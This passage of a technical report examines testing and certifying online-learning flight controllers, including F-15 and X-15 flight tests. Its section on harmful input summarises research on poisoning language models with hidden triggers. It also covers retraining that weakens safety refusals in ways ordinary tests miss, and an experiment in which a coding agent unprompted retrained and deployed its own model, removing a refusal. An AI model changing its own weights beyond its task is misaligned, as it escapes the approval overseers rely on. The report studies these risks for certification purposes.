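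Such statistics could give engineers a normal range for each weight, and a value far outside it would be a reason to investigate. But by the 3/n rule, a weight that stays within a limit chosen beforehand in 300 simulated flights could still exceed it in up to 1 per cent of similar flights. A weight inside its usual range may also be unsafe in combination with the others.

### Controllers that learn by reinforcement

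More recent studies have tested controllers based on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a score for its performance. In *Online Adaptive Incremental Reinforcement Learning Flight Control for a CS-25 Class Aircraft*, Heyer, Kroezen and van Kampen (2020) simulated such a controller on a Cessna Citation, a small business jet. The controller started with no information about how the aircraft would respond. In the runs they show, it learned to follow pitch and roll rate commands in less than 30 seconds.

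The controller uses one neural network, the actor, to move the control surfaces and another, the critic, to estimate how changes in the aircraft's motion will affect future scores. The critic would otherwise learn partly from its own predictions, so its errors could reinforce themselves. To reduce this risk, Heyer and colleagues added a third network that moves 1 per cent of the way towards the critic at each step, and the critic learns from that network's predictions instead.

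Researchers simulated 500 training runs with the extra network and 500 without it, starting each with the elevator randomly out of position. Without the extra network, 26 runs (5.2 per cent) failed. With it, none did, although most runs took about 20 seconds longer to settle on similar behaviour. If the true failure rate with the extra network had still been 5.2 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures in 500 runs would have been less than one in a hundred billion. A modest number of simulations can therefore show very convincingly that one learning rule is better than another, at least in that simulator.

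The same 500 runs are much weaker evidence that the better rule is safe. By the 3/n rule, up to 0.6 per cent of similar training runs could still fail. Heyer and colleagues also assumed perfect sensors and counted a run as a failure only if a number became too large for the computer to store, so a run with an alarming ride but no overflow would have counted as a success.

The German Aerospace Center and Delft University of Technology tested a related controller in more ways before and during flights on a real Citation aircraft. The controller uses measurements to estimate how the aircraft responds, then adjusts its commands to balance tracking errors against control effort. It stores part of what it learns as the coefficients of a quadratic formula and does not use a neural network. But those coefficients change during flight, so testers face the same problem.

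*Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations at 85, 95 and 105 metres per second, all at an altitude of 2,000 metres. The controller tracked commands less accurately at lower speeds. The team fixed this by varying one of its tuning values with the pressure of the oncoming air, which amounts to adding some gain scheduling to a learning controller. They also changed two tuning values by up to 10 per cent and a third by up to 1 per cent, and performance changed smoothly. This is reassuring because a sudden change would suggest that the design was close to an unstable setting.

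They then searched for the simulated aircraft that the controller would handle worst. For roll, they allowed errors of up to 10 per cent in properties such as aileron effectiveness, and moved the centre of gravity by up to three centimetres. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most promising candidates, to search for the values that produced the largest tracking error, and retuned the controller using this worst case. Their general procedure is to repeat the search and retuning until no unsatisfactory case turns up, and then to run many random simulations.

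A genetic algorithm finds bad cases with far fewer runs than random sampling, but it searches only the ranges that engineers give it. An error of 10 per cent is reasonable for an undamaged aircraft, but a jammed stabilator on the F-15 halved the response to a pitch command, which would be far outside such a range. The algorithm can also miss the worst case within the range, so failing to find a problem does not prove that none exists.

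Konatala and colleagues did not test 4 of their 15 specifications, those covering turbulence, the speed and overshoot of the response, engine failure, and handling qualities. They also skipped a planned simulation with the flight hardware because no suitable version of the aircraft model was available. In the case they compared, the simulated and real aircraft responded similarly, though 7 of the 36 flight trials missed the specification.

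### The pilot adapts too

None of these three simulation studies included a pilot who reacted to the controller. Konatala's team explicitly excluded human interaction. In every run, He and colleagues used the same stick movements: full deflection one way for a second, then the other way for a second, then back to the centre. They warn that the pilot and the controller may adapt to each other in harmful ways. They also say that engineers usually model the pilot as a perfect controller, an adversary, or an automaton that makes fixed movements whatever the aircraft does.

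A simple calculation shows why tests need to vary the pilot and the network together. Suppose each correction removes a fraction bpc of the error, where b is the effectiveness of the control surfaces, p is how strongly the pilot reacts, and c is how strongly the network amplifies the command. All three are normally 1. As with the simple controllers in earlier sections, the error grows if the product exceeds 2. Suppose damage halves b to 0.5.

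| Pilot's reaction, p | Network's amplification, c | Fraction removed, bpc | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.05 | 5% of the error remains, with its sign reversed |
| 2.1 | 1 | 1.05 | 5% of the error remains, with its sign reversed |
| 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.205 | The error reverses and grows by 20.5% at each step |

When p and c are both 2.1, the error becomes more than six times as large after ten steps. A test plan that varied p with c fixed at 1, and then c with p fixed at 1, would find nothing wrong at 2.1.

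Testing a grid of values for p and c would reveal this example, but testers cannot hold a real pilot's reaction fixed. If the pilot removes the error first, the network has little left to learn from, and if the network reacts first, the pilot may never need to push harder. The danger arises when both respond to the same error before either response has taken effect. Testers therefore have to reproduce the timing of the reactions as well as their strength, and both vary between pilots.

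Real pilots can fly the simulator instead, but only for a limited number of runs. The 967 runs of the F-15 study would take one pilot more than five hours if each ran to full length, and the grid of 32,768 would take 182 hours. After dozens of simulated jams, a pilot also recognises the failure and knows how the network will respond, so later runs no longer show how a pilot responds to it for the first time. If each pilot can be surprised only once, about 300 pilots would have to fly without any of them losing control to show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of first encounters end in loss of control.

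## Laboratory experiments on what continued learning does to a network

Researchers can test whether learning makes a network worse by continuing to train it long after it first works well and measuring its performance as it learns. They have found that a network can lose old skills or the ability to learn new ones, and that other people can steer its behavior through the inputs it learns from. Most of these experiments used image classifiers and language models, and only some of the results apply to a controller as small as the F-15's.

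### Forgetting

A network forgets when training on new examples changes weights that it also needs for old ones. For example, a network that computes a weighted sum of two inputs, with both weights set to 1, correctly outputs 2 for inputs of (1, 1). It then learns that inputs of (1, 0) should give 0. Only the first weight affects that output, so the learning rule lowers that weight to 0. The network's output for (1, 1) then drops from 2 to 1, although the correct answer is still 2.

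Weights of 0 and 2 would give the right answer for both examples, but training on only the new example won't produce them. If training instead alternates between the old and new examples, and each step removes the error on the current one, the old answer recovers to 1.5 after one round and 1.75 after two, and keeps approaching 2.

Learning a new example does not always change an old answer. If inputs of (1, −1) should give 2, the rule moves the original weights to 2 and 0, and the old answer stays at 2. The rule changes each weight in proportion to its input, so the old answer moves only if the old and new inputs overlap, meaning that the sum of their products is not zero. Here the sum is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. *Pseudorehearsal in actor-critic agents* (2017) traces forgetting in linear networks to this overlap and says that something similar is likely in nonlinear ones. It also says that forgetting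 is worse in online control, where a network seldom receives real feedback and learns mostly from its own predictions.

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) taught a language model with 2 million weights four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting them, and adding modulo 1,000. As the model learned each task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed completely. They then repeated the experiment with replay, the best established remedy, which mixes old examples with new ones, as in the alternating case above. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the model and had it generate examples of the earlier tasks, rather than using stored ones. With these examples in the training data, the model forgot nothing.

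Replay works only if the network has enough capacity for both the old and the new material. Marek and colleagues trained small models on English and then taught them Spanish, with a penalty for changing their earlier behaviour. A model trained on 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per weight improved its Spanish without losing English. One trained on 17,000 tokens per weight had little capacity left, and any gain in Spanish came with some loss of English.

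A different remedy is to change fewer weights. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), a language model's score on old questions fell by 89 per cent after ordinary retraining on new facts. With LoRA, a popular method that trains a small add-on to the network, it fell by 71 per cent. When the researchers updated only the memory slots most specific to the new facts, it fell by 11 per cent, and the model learned just as much. But Marek and colleagues found that LoRA caused more forgetting than ordinary retraining in one of their tests, so changing few weights does not by itself prevent forgetting.

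Replay has a further problem in a damaged aircraft, because it assumes that the old examples are still correct. After a stabilator jams, replaying recordings from the healthy F-15 would teach the network the wrong response, so forgetting may be desirable. Forgetting is harmful when old conditions return, for example if the network adapts to the damage at cruising speed, readapts as the aircraft slows to land, and then has to speed up again for a second approach. A weighted sum with seven weights, like the F-15's pitch network, can meet at most seven independent requirements exactly, so it has little room to store a separate response for each speed. Slower learning also reduces forgetting, as Marek and colleagues confirmed, but a damaged aircraft needs the network to adapt quickly.

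Controller designers can limit forgetting by turning learning off when it isn't needed. *Online Reinforcement Learning Control by Direct Heuristic Dynamic Programming* (2020) mentions real-life experiments in which the networks stopped updating once they had learned the task well enough, to avoid learning from noise. The F-15's dead zones worked in much the same way.

A certifier should therefore ask for the old tests to be repeated after the network has learned something new, possibly more than once. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a language model on two sets of invented biographies and then on new people whose details resembled only one of the sets. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered although the model never saw those biographies again, and then slowly declined. The new training had pushed the model's internal representations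 of all the old facts in one direction, which hid the facts without erasing them. A test during the collapse would have suggested that the facts were gone, and a test during the recovery would have missed the slower loss that followed. The recovery depended on normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network. In the researchers' simplified model, removing normalization made the collapse permanent. The F-15's networks don't use it, so there is no reason to expect them to recover in this way.

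### Loss of plasticity

A network can also keep its old skills but gradually lose the ability to learn new ones, which researchers call loss of plasticity. A single unit that computes relu(wx) shows one cause, where relu turns negative numbers into 0 and x always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose w is 0.2, x is 1, the target is 0, and the learning rule changes the weight by one and a half times the amount needed to correct the error. The weight falls by 0.3 to −0.1, and from then on the unit outputs 0 for every input. The rule adjusts a weight according to how much a small change in it would alter the output. A small change now has no effect, so the unit is "dead" and its weight stays at −0.1 even if the target later becomes 1.

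In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on thousands of tasks of equal difficulty, one after another. Each task was to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. On early tasks the networks classified up to 88 per cent of test pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task they did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden units, and some did worse. In a related test with handwritten digits, up to a quarter of the units had died after 800 tasks. The weights had also grown, which tends to slow learning, and the surviving units had become more alike.

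Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated walking robot, which is closer to a controller. They changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, and a standard learning method adapted worse after each change. Even when the friction never changed, the robot improved for about 3 million steps, then got worse, and after 20 million steps it failed in every trial. A controller's own behaviour affects the data it learns from, so that data can change even in a constant environment.

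Penalising large weights helped in many of these tests, but continual backpropagation worked best. It occasionally replaces one of the least useful units with a new one that has random incoming weights. In one of the image tests, it replaced a unit in the final layer about once every 200 updates, and the network kept its ability to learn.

A certifier would have two worries about this remedy. First, it puts a random step back into the learning rule, although designers can make that step repeatable by storing the random numbers. Second, its measure of usefulness gives little weight to older activity. Dohare and colleagues used a running average in which a contribution from 100 steps ago counts for only 37 per cent as much as the latest one. At the F-15's 80 steps a second, 100 steps take 1.25 seconds, so a unit needed only in a stall would look useless after a few seconds of normal flight.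 The designers of a controller would need to average over a much longer period, or list units that the program must not replace.

Later work has extended the finding to language models. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in rotation. After each full cycle, they copied the model, measured how quickly the copy learned Vietnamese, and discarded the copy. All the models eventually learned Vietnamese more slowly. The two smallest began to decline after the first cycle, and a model with 83 million weights only after the seventh. Larger models declined later, but doubling a model's size less than doubled the time before the decline. The decline also occurred when the researchers mixed the languages together from the start, and they found no single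 cause that would suggest a remedy.

Other recent results are more encouraging. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that raising the learning rate again can restore much of a network's lost ability to learn. According to *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026), the loss is less of a problem when conditions change gradually, while most earlier experiments changed them abruptly. That would make it less of a problem for a network compensating for a wearing bearing than for one coping with a jammed stabilator. But Dohare and colleagues also tested a slowly changing problem, and the error still rose.

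The learner in that test had just five hidden units, so even a small controller can lose plasticity. *FIRE* (2026) notes that linear networks do not, citing Dohare and colleagues among others. The picture experiment is poor evidence for this because the researchers reset the linear network before every task, but the arithmetic is convincing. With an input of 1, the one-weight network described earlier halves its distance to the target at each step, whether its weight starts at 0 or at 1,000. The F-15's networks are also weighted sums, so they should learn about as readily after a thousand hours as on the first day, unless a weight has already reached its hard limit and needs to go further. Their learning rule also pulls weights towards zero, much like the penalty that helped the larger networks.

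If a controller has hidden units, a successful demonstration of learning before delivery is weak evidence that it will still learn well years later. Engineers could check this with a procedure based on the Vietnamese test. After a flight, they could copy the current weights into a simulator, give the copy a standard failure, and measure how long it takes to adapt. If that time rises from one inspection to the next, they would have a reason to reset the network.

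### Harmful input

An online learning network learns from whatever reaches its sensors, so anyone who controls those inputs has some control over its weights. Even without an attacker, a small steady disturbance was enough to drive an adaptive controller unstable in simulations by Rohrs and colleagues. Recent inputs can also have a lot of influence. In the one-weight network, for example, a single false target counts as much as all the earlier targets together.

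Researchers call the deliberate version poisoning. Their main recent experiments concern data sets assembled before training, not live streams of inputs. A live stream is probably harder to defend, because engineers can inspect a data set for weeks, while a controller learns from a measurement within a fraction of a second.

Adding good data does not reliably protect a network from bad data. Souly and colleagues trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and found that 250 poisoned documents compromised all of them to a similar degree, even though the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). A rule that allowed a fixed share of suspect examples, such as one in 10,000, would therefore become less protective as the data set grew.

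Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that clean data can make poisoned data more effective. In one experiment they took a small network that reads handwritten digits and retrained it on 500 poisoned images and a set of correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. The poisoned images showed digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7. The retrained network misread only 9.8 per cent of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5 per cent. Without the patch, the network misread at most 0.3 per cent of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s, so an ordinary accuracy test would have revealed almost nothing. Adding 9,000 more 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead had no such effect.

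A weighted sum can behave in the same way. Suppose the first input, with a value of 3, represents the task, and the second, with a value of 1, represents the patch. The poisoned examples contain both and have a target output of 1. Starting from weights of zero, the learning rule changes each weight in proportion to its input and arrives at 0.3 and 0.1, so the patch by itself produces an output of only 0.1. If training also includes clean examples, with inputs of (3, 0) and a target of 0, the task's weight must be 0 to fit them. The patch's weight must then be 1 to fit the poisoned examples, so the patch by itself produces the full output of 1.

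Clarke and colleagues express this as a formula for the share L of the unwanted behaviour that the network will show:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, q measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, and a and c represent the training method's resistance to blaming the task and the patch respectively. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of about 3 per cent, and adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises it to 76 per cent. In a language-model experiment with the same numbers of examples, the unwanted behaviour was answering in German whenever a certain name appeared, and adding the clean examples raised its rate from 0 to 72 per cent. The constants are illustrative, so the close match is not a test of the formula.

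This explanation does not require a large network, and inputs that always occur together are common in aircraft. Still, the effect may be weaker in a controller like the F-15's. When Clarke and colleagues replaced their usual training method with plain gradient descent, which is closer to the F-15's rule, the German answers disappeared. In another experiment, the model still learned the unwanted behaviour but no longer linked it to the name.

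A certifier can't tell whether inputs are harmless by examining them one at a time, because their effect depends on what else the network learns. A novelty detector, which flags unfamiliar inputs, might not help either, because the clean examples that complete the damage look normal. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that reveal where data came from, but have not tested this. For a small controller, the most dependable protection is probably a hard limit on each weight, which caps the effect of any input but does not rule out unsafe combinations of weights.

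### Safety training in language models

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can weaken these refusals because they depend on the same weights as everything else the model does. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen and colleagues (2025) retrained 24 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights on data that included a small proportion of harmful examples. The larger models picked up harmful behaviour significantly more readily than the smaller ones.

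The damage may also not show in normal use. Clarke and colleagues retrained a model on examples of an assistant gaming a test, each with an instruction that explicitly asked it to. Developers use such instructions in the hope that the model will misbehave only when told to. After training on these examples alone, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to 6.7 per cent of unrelated questions when given that instruction, up from 4.3 per cent before retraining. When four fifths of the training examples were clean, the rate was 15.7 per cent. The same model's rate under an ordinary instruction was only 4.5 per cent, so a safety test using ordinary instructions would have missed the change.

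Replay might help here as well. Marek and colleagues used replay to almost eliminate forgetting in a commercial model with about a billion weights while teaching it a language for designing computer chips. However, they measured the model's science and general knowledge but did not measure refusals.

In all these cases, a person decided to retrain the model. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the AI security research company Irregular, describes an experiment in which a program made that decision. One model powered both a coding agent (a program that edits software on its own) and an application that translated plain English into an invented query language. The application got every test query wrong. The researchers told the agent that users were receiving incorrect answers and asked it to fix the problem, without mentioning training. The agent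 had access to the application's code, the model's weights and training tools, and it could deploy a new model. It identified the model as the cause, retrained it, and installed the new version, which would also run future copies of the agent.

Irregular found that the agents proposed retraining a model more often when they had the tools and weights to do it, and less often when the application's code offered an obvious fix. Capable models proposed retraining even when nothing in the task suggested it, but were less reliable at completing the update. In further tests, an agent's retraining removed a refusal that the model had learned, and a retrained model could repeat sensitive information after losing access to the source. Both changes affected every service that used the model.

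This is retraining in separate batches rather than continuous online learning, but it also means that the system in service is no longer the one that people tested for approval. Irregular recommends that organisations control whether an agent may change a model at all, and separately evaluate and approve any model that results. The F-15's designers had a much easier version of this problem because the networks could not alter their own learning rule or weight limits.

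## Flight tests of learning controllers

Flight tests put a learning controller on a real aircraft, usually with a pilot reacting to it. Engineers have flown few such controllers because the tests are expensive and can be dangerous. An aircraft with one of the first adaptive controllers was in a fatal accident in 1967, nearly 40 years before NASA let neural networks adjust the F-15's controls.

### The X-15 accident

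The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew nearly 200 times between 1959 and 1968, at up to 6.7 times the speed of sound. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller, the Honeywell MH-96, which had no neural network and adjusted only its gains. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky explain in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that the controller measured its own output at the frequencies where an unstable aircraft would start to oscillate. It raised the gain when the oscillation was below a set threshold and lowered it when the oscillation was above. This kept the gain close to the highest stable value throughout the flight. Pilots generally rated this aircraft as high as or higher than the two with fixed gains, especially during re-entry.

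On 15 November 1967, the motor of an experiment on an X-15's wing caused electrical arcing at high altitude, although the experiment had flown at lower altitudes without trouble. The disturbance reached the guidance and control electronics, and the aircraft drifted off its heading. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) puts the loss of control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from a spin at about 118,000 feet but was then diving upside down. The MH-96 controller went into a limit cycle, an oscillation that persists at a steady size, and this prevented him from pulling out of the dive. The aircraft broke up at about 65,000 feet, and Adams was killed.

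The adaptive controller therefore prevented a recovery but did not start the accident. NASA (2015) also blames poor communication from the ground and a modified cockpit instrument that did not show which mode it was in. Engineers had considered the oscillation harmless by itself. NASA's reviewers explained it with describing-function analysis, an old mathematical method for predicting when certain nonlinear systems will oscillate. Jeb Orr, one of the reviewers, thinks designers relying only on simulation today might not find it.

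Dydek and colleagues reproduced much of the accident in simulation by assuming that the electrical fault had removed 80 per cent of one control surface's effect. A modern adaptive controller recovered from the same simulated fault, and they concluded that it would have made all of the X-15's flights safe. One simulation of an assumed fault cannot support such a broad claim, and this one did not reproduce Adams's recovery from the spin.

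The crash of X-15 Flight 3-65 is the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system, according to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014). In a slide, Burken and colleagues blame the crash for a decline in research on adaptive control. Dydek and colleagues describe more of a change of direction, with theorists turning from improving performance to proving stability.

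### The first F-15 networks

The first neural network on NASA's F-15, in 1999, was frozen, so it kept any errors from its training. It replaced large tables of aerodynamic data and gave the controller values such as how strongly the aircraft pitches when its angle of attack changes. Williams-Hayes (2004), in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System*, reports that engineers had trained it on data for square engine nozzles, although the aircraft had round ones. The aircraft handled poorly in pitch during the flights, and the engineers discovered the mistake only afterward.

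When the project resumed in 2001, the team kept the faulty network to see whether an online learning system could find the error. In the summer of 2003, an onboard program estimated the aircraft's aerodynamic parameters from its motion, and a second network learned how these estimates differed from the stored values. In two automatic manoeuvres of 15 seconds each, the program estimated the error in the parameter relating angle of attack to pitching as 0.0025 and 0.0024, more than half the stored value. Other estimates were less repeatable. For one parameter, the estimated errors were 0.0017 and 0.0030.

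The system recorded these estimates without passing them to the controller. In simulation, using them improved predicted pitch handling from Level 2 to Level 1, the best grade. A flight test that only records the estimates is fairly safe because nothing the network learns can move a control surface. For the same reason, the test cannot show what happens when a network's corrections change the motion the network is learning from.

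### Flying formation with a jammed tail surface

The second-generation networks helped control the aircraft. In tests, the team locked the left stabilator at its trim position (the angle that keeps the aircraft in steady flight), or at −2 or −4 degrees from it. Two pilots flew formation with another aircraft, first moving into position (gross acquisition) and then holding it precisely (fine tracking). The −2 and −4 degree failures jolted the aircraft when they began. But Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that once the controller had re-trimmed the aircraft, all three failures had practically the same effect on its response in this task.

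The pilots rated each task on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). A pilot chooses a rating by answering up to three questions:

- Is the aircraft controllable? If not, the rating is 10.
- Can the pilot perform the task adequately with a tolerable workload? If not, the rating is 7, 8 or 9.
- Is the aircraft satisfactory without improvement? If not, the rating is 4, 5 or 6. If it is, the rating is 1, 2 or 3, which corresponds to Level 1.

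The pilots also rated the aircraft's tendency toward pilot-induced oscillation from 1 (no tendency) to 6 (worst). In this kind of oscillation, the pilot's corrections are out of step with the aircraft's motion and keep it swinging. With the networks on, pilot B sometimes rated pitch and roll separately.

| Stabilator | Pilot | Gross acquisition, networks off | Gross acquisition, networks on | Fine tracking, networks off | Fine tracking, networks on | Oscillation, networks off | Oscillation, networks on |
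|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | A | 2 | – | 2 | – | 1 | – |
| Working | B | 3 | – | 2 | – | 2 | – |
| 0° from trim | A | 6, later 3 | 3 | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4, later 3 | 4 to 3 |
| 0° from trim | B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 pitch, 7 roll | 4 | 2 pitch, 4 roll |
| −2° from trim | A | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| −2° from trim | B | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 pitch, 7 roll | 2 | 2 pitch, 5 roll |
| −4° from trim | A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
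| −4° from trim | B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 pitch, 4 roll | 2 | 2 pitch, 2 roll |

The networks brought no consistent improvement. Pilot A's fine-tracking rating improved by one point in one case and stayed the same in the other two, if the first attempt is left out. Pilot B never gave a better fine-tracking rating with the networks on, and twice rated roll at 7, meaning he could not do the task adequately with a tolerable workload.

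The networks did have some of the intended effects. At −2 degrees, pilot A said that the aircraft felt less sluggish. Consistent with this, the frequency of the strongest pitch response, calculated from the recorded weights, rose from about 2.1 to almost 3 radians per second. Near that frequency, the unwanted roll caused by a pitch command fell by about 30 per cent.

### One weight and one dead zone

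To find out why pilot B's aircraft oscillated, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the weights from the end of each run into a mathematical model and held them constant. For the −2 degree run, they then varied individual weights. The main cause of the unusual roll response was the pitch network's weight on the roll command, which had reached 0.33. Whenever the pilot moved the stick sideways, this weight added a pitch correction that reduced the unwanted pitching but distorted the roll response. When they set the weight to 0 in the model, the roll response looked more normal, but the unwanted pitching increased.

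Changing another weight, the roll network's weight on its own command, could have corrected the roll response with no apparent drawback. In the model, moving this weight from −0.15 to its limit of −0.5 restored the desired response. It did not move there in flight because formation flying mainly requires pitch corrections, and the roll errors stayed inside the weight's dead zone even during the oscillation. The dead zones, which were sized for a healthy aircraft and unsuitable for a damaged one, therefore allowed the pitch network to keep learning while this roll weight stayed almost fixed.

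In the −4 degree run, pilot B rated roll at 4 and encountered no oscillation. The pitch network's weight on the roll command was again fairly high, but this time the roll network's weight was large enough to offset it. This may be because the failure gave the aircraft a bigger initial jolt. In the −2 degree run, most of the roll weight's learning happened in the first few seconds after the failure, so a bigger jolt could have produced more learning.

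These three runs are some evidence that learning history matters in flight. The same pilot flew the same task with failures that should have felt nearly identical after re-trimming, but two of the runs left the networks with weights that made roll control worse. The conditions were not perfectly matched, so the evidence is weaker than a controlled experiment would give. Testing only the largest failure, on the assumption that it was the hardest case, would have missed the problem that appeared with pilot B.

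### The pilots were learning too

Pilot A's first flight with the jammed stabilator and the networks off went badly, with ratings of 6 for gross acquisition and 5 for fine tracking. Testing stopped before the pilot could try the same failure with the networks on. When pilot A flew it again on a later date, still without the networks, both ratings improved to 3. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes concluded that the pilots had learned to fly with the failure. During formation flying, the pilots had unconsciously begun to move the stick diagonally for what was essentially a pitch task.

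Pilot A's improvement with practice made the baseline unreliable. The networks appear to improve fine tracking from 5 to 3 when compared with the pilot's first baseline flight, but make no difference when compared with the second. The first comparison includes the benefit of practice, while by the second flight practice had left the networks little to improve. The first flight is closer to the situation that matters, because an airline pilot whose aircraft is suddenly damaged will not have practised.

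The pilot's habits can also change what the network learns. Suppose a pilot always moves the stick diagonally, so that the roll command is half the pitch command, and the network should give a pitch correction of 1 when the pitch command is 1. Starting from zero, the weights grow in proportion to their inputs and reach 0.8 for the pitch command and 0.4 for the roll command, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1. The output is correct as long as the pilot keeps moving the stick diagonally. If the pilot then gives a roll command of 1 with no pitch command, the network adds an unwanted pitch correction of 0.4.

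Bosworth and Williams-Hayes suggest that the diagonal movements may have affected the weights of the F-15's neural network, although they did not test this separately. If so, a later pilot with different habits might have trouble with a network that had worked well for the first.

### An aircraft made less stable

In another test, NASA made the aircraft less stable in pitch. The F-15's canards normally move with the angle of attack, and the team multiplied this movement by a number it could select in flight. A multiplier of 1 left the canards working normally, and increasingly negative multipliers made the aircraft less stable. At −1.75, the aircraft was barely stable with the conventional controller alone.

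Bosworth used two margins to measure how close the aircraft was to instability. The gain margin here is the amount by which the gain could fall, because the danger was too little gain. In earlier sections it was the amount by which the gain could rise. A margin of 1.7 decibels (dB) allows a fall of 18 per cent, and one of 5.0 dB allows 44 per cent. The phase margin is the extra delay that the system can tolerate, expressed as an angle, with 360 degrees for a full cycle of oscillation. Dividing it by the frequency at which Bosworth measured it gives the delay in seconds.

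| Canard multiplier | Gain margin, networks off | Gain margin, networks on | Phase margin, networks off | Phase margin, networks on | Tolerable delay, networks off | Tolerable delay, networks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5.3 dB | 6.3 dB | 47.3° | 47.1° | 0.24 s | 0.21 s |
| −1.0 | 3.1 dB | 6.5 dB | 41.3° | 47.3° | 0.24 s | 0.20 s |
| −1.25 | 2.5 dB | 4.6 dB | 27.6° | 41.3° | 0.21 s | 0.22 s |
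| −1.5 | 1.7 dB | 5.0 dB | 17.4° | 46.3° | 0.15 s | 0.21 s |
| −1.75 | 0.6 dB | Not flown | 12.4° | Not flown | 0.12 s | Not flown |

At −1.5, the networks raised the phase margin from 17.4 to 46.3 degrees and the gain margin from 1.7 to 5.0 dB. This is the clearest benefit the second-generation networks showed in flight. The improvement looks smaller when measured as tolerable delay, which rose from 0.15 to 0.21 seconds, because the networks also made the controller respond to faster motions. For the two mildest failures, the tolerable delay fell slightly.

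The networks' weights did not settle, however. Before each measurement, the pilot flew a set series of manoeuvres, including rolls and steep turns, which also trained the networks. The weight on pitch error changed more for larger failures, as the designers would have wanted, but the weights on accumulated pitch error and angle of attack did not clearly converge in those cases. The series ended with a frequency sweep, in which the pilot moved the stick back and forth faster and faster. At the highest frequencies, the aircraft could not keep up with the stick, and the learning rule changed the weights to correct an error that no controller could have removed.

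When the pilot repeated the sweep at −1.5 without resetting the weights, they kept changing, and the weight on the pitch command reached its limit of −0.5. The aircraft now followed its reference model more closely, but the higher gain left less room for further increase. The calculated response also began to show a resonance at about 15 radians per second (2.4 Hz). Bosworth warns that continued learning could eventually make the aircraft's structure vibrate. The learning rule doesn't measure the stability margins, so learning can keep reducing them until the aircraft oscillates and the oscillation appears as an error.

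### Why fixed weights give only an approximate margin

The usual stability margin calculation assumes that the controller does not change. Bosworth therefore fixed each weight at its average over the frequency sweep, a choice he called somewhat arbitrary. The real weights were changing during the sweep, so the resulting margins are for a different controller from the one that flew. For example, a weight that moved steadily from −0.1 to −0.5 would average −0.3, but the controller would be using −0.5 by the end of the sweep.

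Checking the fixed controller at every moment would not fully solve the problem, because switching between two stable controllers can be unstable. Suppose an aircraft has a pitch error and a roll error, and its controller has two settings. With the first, the next pitch error is twice the current roll error, and the next roll error is zero. With the second, the next roll error is twice the current pitch error, and the next pitch error is zero. Either setting used alone removes all error within two steps. But if the controller alternates between them, starting with the second, a pitch error of 1 becomes a roll error of 2, then a pitch error of 4, and the error keeps doubling.

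A fixed-weight margin also leaves out the network's reaction. It can predict what would happen if the gain fell by 44 per cent and the weights stayed the same, but in flight the extra error could change the weights, which might help the aircraft recover or make matters worse.

The approximation can be good if the weights change much more slowly than the aircraft moves. Bosworth calculated the aircraft's response using weights from different moments and found that the results lay on either side of the response measured in flight. This reasonably supports using the margins to compare the aircraft with and without the networks. But a certifier who required a minimum margin would need to know the lowest margin reached during learning, and would need evidence that the weight changes themselves were safe.

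### The redesigned networks

Burken and colleagues later flew a revised version called Gen2a. They replaced the inputs that had tended to drive weights in one direction, gave each axis a single dead zone, and added a term that made the weights decay. They also reduced the learning rate during large inputs, using a formula that for one input B simplifies to

Ĝ = G / (1 + RB²)

where G is the normal adaptation gain, Ĝ the reduced one, and R a constant that the designers choose. If R is 1, an input of 0.5 reduces the gain by a fifth, while an input of 3 reduces it by nine tenths. This makes the network learn more cautiously during violent manoeuvres, when delays cause large errors.

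With the left stabilator jammed at trim, pilots banked the aircraft from side to side. In the example that Burken and colleagues show, the largest roll-rate error was about 14 degrees per second without networks, about the same or worse with the second-generation networks, and 7 with Gen2a. For fine tracking in formation, the average Cooper-Harper ratings were 4 without networks, 5 with the second generation, and 3 with Gen2a.

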